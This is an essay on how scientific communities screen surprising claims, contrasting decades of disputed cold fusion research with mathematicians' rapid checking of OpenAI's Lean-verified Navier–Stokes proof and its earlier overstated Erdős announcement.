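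The US Department of Energy's panel did not report until November. It found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would provide useful energy, and said that such fusion would require "an entirely new nuclear process". It advised against special funding but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. Most people remember the panel's verdict as harsher than it was, as they do with ALPAC's report on machine translation.

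### Why the failed replications were hard to interpret

Messinger and colleagues argue that most of the failed replications of 1989 did not repeat the original experiment. The short paper that Fleischmann and Pons published that April left out important details, including exactly how they had prepared the palladium, so other researchers improvised. A patent application that became public about a year later gave more information but was still incomplete. This is a fair point about the evidence, but much of the blame lies with Fleischmann and Pons, who told the world's press about their discovery before telling other scientists how to reproduce it.

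The effect was also unreliable by their own account. Peter Hagelstein, a cold fusion researcher at MIT, says they reported excess heat in 10 to 20 per cent of their cathodes, whereas a well-known failed attempt at MIT used only one cathode. If the true figure was 15 per cent, a laboratory that tested one cathode would have an 85 per cent chance of seeing nothing, even if cold fusion was real. It would have to test 19 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the effect at least once.

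Failed tests that are weak evidence individually can still be strong evidence together. If 20 laboratories each tested one cathode, and each had an 85 per cent chance of missing a real effect, the chance that all of them would miss it is 0.85²⁰, or about 4 per cent. But this assumes that they all followed the right recipe. If they all left out the same unknown ingredient, their failures are very weak evidence against the effect, however many there were.

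The panel's co-chairman Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel prize in physics, threatened to resign unless the report opened with a preamble he had drafted. In it he pointed out that supporters could dismiss any failed experiment as one of the times when cold fusion did not work, but that even one short, valid success would be revolutionary. Sceptics lost patience because supporters could explain away every failure. Claimants who can do that have to provide a recipe that works, and after 37 years nobody has produced one that most physicists accept.

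### From disbelieved to disreputable

In April 1989 John Maddox, the editor of Nature, responded to cold fusion with ordinary criticism, recommending "robust scepticism" and complaining that control experiments were missing. A year later his colleague David Lindley asked whether "unrestrained mockery" might have got rid of cold fusion sooner. Lindley admired the confidence with which Lord Kelvin had dismissed geology and Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy, although both men had been wrong.

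The historian Melinda Baldwin, whom Messinger and colleagues cite, writes that newspapers took Nature's scepticism as proof that scientists were rejecting the claims. Maddox had some reason to be strict, because scientists had criticised him for publishing a paper in 1988 that seemed to support homeopathy, even though he printed a sceptical editorial with it.

Goodstein saw the consequences in December 1993, when his friend Francesco Scaramuzzi, an Italian physicist, spoke about cold fusion at the University of Rome. Scaramuzzi reported that new experiments had answered all three of Lewis's objections. They also suggested why the heat came and went, since it appeared only when the palladium held at least 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. The professors listened politely but, in Goodstein's view, only regretted that such a good physicist was still obsessed with the subject.

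Goodstein also noticed that isolation was making the research worse. Respectable journals almost never published it, so it missed the usual scrutiny, and researchers who felt under siege avoided criticising one another. Cranks flourished as a result. A field's bad reputation can therefore become more deserved over time, and an outsider looking at the field later may see poor work without knowing how much of it the exclusion caused.

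Julian Schwinger's Nobel prize gave him only limited protection when he took cold fusion seriously. He thought it was worth asking what mechanism could produce the effect Fleischmann and Pons reported, though he did not claim to know whether they were right. When he submitted a paper on this in 1989, the reviewers were so contemptuous that he resigned from the American Physical Society.

### How the trap works

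Price's account of the reputation trap describes a loop:

1. Laboratories fail to reproduce a result, and scientists conclude that it is false.
2. Leading scientists and journals ridicule the subject as well as rejecting it.
3. Researchers see that taking an interest would cost them standing, so most stay away.
4. The few who continue can't publish in journals that others read.
5. Other scientists hear of no good new evidence, so they remain confident in the old verdict.

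Some direct testimony supports the third and fourth steps. In 2009 the television programme 60 Minutes sent Rob Duncan, a physicist at the University of Missouri, to inspect an Israeli laboratory. He had assumed cold fusion was long dead, but came back convinced that the excess heat was real. After the broadcast, an angry Ivy League professor telephoned him, refused to go through the data and called researchers like him charlatans. A US Navy scientist said others had considered the subject "a career ender". Two Swedish physicists wrote a paper proposing an explanation for Rossi's results, but a plasma physics journal declined to review it and the arXiv preprint server refused to post it.

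Some researchers have avoided the name "cold fusion". In 2020 NASA scientists reported fusion in deuterium held inside a metal, and one of them, who had worked in the cold fusion community for years, insisted, "What we did was not cold fusion". The team had a physical reason for the distinction, because they set off the reactions with energetic radiation, but Price thinks they were also protecting their reputations.

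These stories come mainly from people who feel badly treated. They are good evidence that scientists penalise interest in cold fusion, but they don't show that the neglected results were right. Price calls the sceptics' reasoning circular, because they dismiss new experiments on the grounds that the old ones failed. This is only partly fair, because a physicist who has never heard of the 1989 replications could still reject a claim of large amounts of heat without radiation, since it conflicts with what is known about how nuclei fuse.

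### Is dismissal too expensive?

Price mainly argues that wrongly dismissing a cheap, clean source of energy could do enormous harm, while a fruitless investigation wastes only some time and money. On this view, the Department of Energy's panel asked the wrong question. It found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would be useful, but it should have asked whether there was convincing evidence that it would not.

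A reader of Jerry Coyne's post on Why Evolution Is True gives the best practical answer to this. Funders always have more proposals than money, so they have to compare cold fusion with other research, including other risky energy research. If they fund a claim that turns out to be false, they lose whatever the money would have achieved elsewhere.

Coyne argues that there is an "anti-reputation trap", since the first person to confirm cold fusion would win a Nobel prize. This incentive may be weaker than it sounds, because a young physicist who sees one chance in a thousand of a Nobel prize and a good chance of never getting a permanent job will probably choose another subject. Price would add a large cash prize for the first reliable replication. Another of Coyne's readers objects that rewarding only positive results encourages people to find them, so it might be better to pay for well-designed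 tests whatever their outcome.

### Rossi as a test of the argument

Price had bet a dinner on Andrea Rossi's reactor, and the case gives some idea of how well the policy works. In 2015 Price was impressed by reports of excess heat and changes in the fuel during a month-long test, and of a one-megawatt plant running in Florida. He thought fraud and large errors were becoming less likely and suspected that cold fusion would soon be mainstream.

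The physicist Ethan Siegel had already explained in 2014 what was wrong with that test, as Coyne pointed out on Why Evolution Is True. Rossi had helped to load the fuel, start the reactor, shut it down and remove the powder afterwards, so even a reader who knew little nuclear physics could see that he could have tampered with the fuel. One of the supposedly independent testers was a longtime collaborator, and most of the others had worked on his devices before. Siegel wanted reputable scientists to run the test without Rossi, measure all the heat in a closed system and look for gamma rays.

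Rossi's American backer refused to pay an \$89 million fee after the Florida trial. Rossi sued, then dropped the case in a 2017 settlement. Price attended a demonstration in Stockholm that November, but neither it nor the court documents gave him much confidence. In 2019 three physicists judged the bets Price had made with his critics. They agreed that neither Rossi nor Robert Godes, another inventor Price had backed, had shown that his device was more likely than not to work, though they were more open than some of the critics to the idea that the field deserved attention.

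By then Price had moved his hopes to other companies. He later put the probability that the Japanese firm Clean Planet was producing heat that chemistry could not explain at 80 per cent or more. The Japanese business press expected the firm to have a commercial boiler in 2023, but Messinger and colleagues, writing after that date, still describe a working prototype reactor as a future possibility.

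None of this refutes the principle that high stakes justify looking at unlikely claims, which requires a probability of perhaps only 5 per cent. But somebody has to estimate that probability, and Price's more confident estimates have so far been too high. Goldman's novice would take this track record into account, and might accept Price's argument about stakes but want someone else to estimate the probability.

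### Google's search and what followed

Google decided to re-examine cold fusion in about 2015. It spent about \$10 million on roughly a dozen projects involving some 30 researchers, and kept the programme confidential until 2019, when Nature published the results. The researchers found no evidence of the effects that Fleischmann and Pons had claimed, but they struggled to get enough deuterium into the palladium to create the conditions in which supporters expect fusion. They concluded that scepticism was justified but that nobody could yet rule cold fusion out. Messinger and colleagues complain that even these experiments were not exact replications, because the original recipe was still unavailable.

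Google's failure to find evidence of cold fusion made the subject more respectable. The European Union awarded nearly €10 million to two projects in 2020, and its description of one of them mentioned Google's work. A group of US Navy, Army and civilian laboratories began its own tests, and the Navy scientist behind them said the idea came from the paper in Nature. In 2022 ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for risky research, announced a programme that gave about \$10 million to eight projects. Google had given these funders no new evidence that cold fusion was real, but its work showed them that a famous company and a famous journal were willing to be associated with the subject.

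ARPA-E asked its researchers to focus on detecting neutrons, gamma rays and other particles. Small errors can produce an apparent excess of heat, whereas a clear burst of neutrons would be hard to explain without a nuclear reaction. The aim is a "reference experiment" that any competent laboratory could repeat.

The newest results are interesting, but they are far from a power source and none confirms what Fleischmann and Pons announced. Messinger and colleagues cite a 2025 physics paper reporting signs of a previously unknown way for deuterium nuclei to react at very low energies, and a 2024 Japanese paper reporting unexplained heat from layered metals and hydrogen. In 2025, Curtis Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia, which had taken part in Google's programme, reported in Nature that loading palladium with extra deuterium by electrolysis increased fusion by about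 15 per cent. But the group was already producing fusion by firing deuterium ions at the metal, and the apparatus used vastly more energy than it produced.

Messinger and colleagues go further and think it highly probable that the critics of 1989 dismissed some interesting new science. They disclose that Messinger and Metzler work on an MIT team in the ARPA-E programme, and that both received money from the Anthropocene Institute, whose president has invested in Godes's company. Their account of how scientists treated the field is well documented, but their probability estimates need support from people with less at stake.

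### Lending Cambridge's name

Price and Martin Rees had planned to make neglected risks respectable enough to study, doing deliberately what Google did for cold fusion. Price calls their Cambridge centre a "reputational counterweight". Once the risks were respectable, researchers could find out which deserved more attention and which they could safely forget.

The second stage is essential, because a famous name makes false claims more respectable as well as true ones. It works best when somebody can run a decisive test once the subject has attention, and many extreme risks don't allow one. A backer's name can also make a claim less credible. Coyne distrusts the Templeton World Charity Foundation for mixing science with religion, and he treated its support for Price's work as a reason for suspicion.

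### How mathematicians screen claimed proofs

Mathematicians also have to screen outside claims, since amateurs regularly send them solutions to famous problems. In his 2008 blog post *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how to decide within ten minutes whether such a solution is worth reading. Some of his signs are social cues. The best known is that the authors did not use TeX, the program nearly all mathematicians use to typeset their papers. Others are that they ignore earlier work, fill pages with standard material or dwell on the philosophical importance of their result.

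His other signs concern the mathematics. The method may conflict with a known proof that such methods cannot work, seem too weak for the problem, or prove too much. For example, someone might argue that no fast program can solve a certain hard puzzle. If the same argument would also apply to an easy puzzle that a fast program can solve, it must be wrong, and a reader can know this without finding the faulty line.

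A language model can easily produce TeX, a good bibliography and a modest introduction, whether or not the proof is right, so AI has probably made this part of Aaronson's list much less useful. The mathematical signs should stay useful for longer, but readers need more knowledge to use them.

### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found existing papers that solved the ten problems.

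Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians, so an accurate announcement would have deserved credit. The mistake was quick to expose because anyone could look up the papers. It gave mathematicians a specific reason to be cautious about OpenAI's next claim and to ask how much of the work other people had already done.

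### A million-dollar problem

OpenAI made a far bigger claim eleven months later. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with its density set to 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and *f* any outside force. Engineers use them every day, but nobody had known whether a smooth flow could break down, with its velocity becoming infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered \$1 million for a proof of any one of four statements:

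| Statement | Outside force | What it says |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | In unlimited space, a smooth flow always stays smooth |
| B | None | The same for flows that repeat regularly in space |
| C | Smooth force allowed | In unlimited space, some smooth flow breaks down |
| D | Smooth force allowed | The same for flows that repeat regularly in space |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that a fluid flow can break down. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the company says this establishes statements C and D of the prize problem. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinking and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and reached the proof in 88 hours. They took another 17 hours to write and check a version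 in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, criticised OpenAI for announcing the result on a call with reporters, whereas the mathematicians it was in dispute with had published Lean proofs of their work. But OpenAI's page from the same date links to a paper and a Lean proof, so Stan may have written the headline before these were available.

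### What a Lean check settles

An author who uses Lean writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a form that a computer can read. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. If every step passes, the theorem follows, unless the checking program has a bug. Authors can leave gaps to fill in later or add their own axioms, but anyone can use Lean to list the assumptions behind a finished proof.

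Lean cannot check whether the theorem matches what its author meant. Statement C is that for a certain starting flow and force, no smooth solution exists for all time. If the author accidentally defined "solution" so strictly that no flow could qualify, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept the proof even though it had nothing to do with fluids. A mathematician has to read the definitions to rule this out. That is still much easier than checking a long proof line by line, because Lean would have rejected the proof if there were a mistake anywhere else.

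Even the correct formal statement may not answer the question people care about most, which is whether a fluid can break down with no outside force. Statements A and B concern that unforced case, so both could be true even if C and D are also true. If OpenAI's vortex needs the smooth force that the company describes, it satisfies the Clay Institute's wording but leaves the unforced question open.

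### How mathematicians reacted

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s \$1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the first day that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result, but added "if the result holds up". NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported two weeks later that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, so the Clay Institute may never have to give a formal verdict.

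They complained that they could not learn from it. James Maynard, of Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper was "not written for humans" but might help the field after serious rewriting. In his list, Aaronson warns readers against papers that plunge into technicalities without explaining a new idea, but this paper was right even though it apparently did something similar.

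The other dispute was about credit. Martin Hairer, of the Swiss university EPFL, told NPR that mathematicians had sensed for some time that people were close to a solution. Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians were exchanging rumours before the announcement about where the proof had come from. OpenAI denied all the allegations. Lean can't settle this dispute because it only checks whether a proof is correct.

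On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Maynard and Hairer, published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group, which Hairer joined. The group will help review and publicise new results but will have no say in how fast the company pursues them. Lean can greatly reduce the work of finding mistakes in such results, but people will still have to decide which are new, which matter and what anyone can learn from them.

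### Cost, embarrassment and standing

The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the difficulty of checking probably explains much of the contrast. Google spent \$10 million and several years on cold fusion without settling the question, whereas mathematicians had good evidence about OpenAI's proof on the day it appeared. It also matters who does the work of checking. Fleischmann and Pons left other laboratories to work out their procedure, while OpenAI did most of the checking itself and published the result in a form that others could rerun. Because looking took so little effort, it was reasonable for a mathematician to do so even if she had thought the claim very unlikely.

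Easy checking also limits the damage from an earlier embarrassment. The failures of 1989 hurt cold fusion's reputation for decades because no later researcher could produce a quick, decisive demonstration. The Erdős episode was less than a year old when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, but mathematicians could check whether the proof was correct without trusting the company. They remained suspicious about how the system had found the proof, because for that they had to rely on the company's word.

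A claimant's standing seems to matter most before anyone has checked the claim. Laboratories around the world rushed to repeat Fleischmann's experiment partly because of his reputation, but it did not protect him when they failed to reproduce his results. OpenAI's proof got immediate attention because of the company's fame and money. An unknown mathematician with an equally good Lean file might have waited much longer for somebody to read her definitions, but once somebody had, her proof would have been just as convincing. If anyone can find ARPA-E's reference experiment, it would similarly make standing matter less in cold fusion, because a physicist could check for neutrons without first having to decide whether to trust the person who built the cell.
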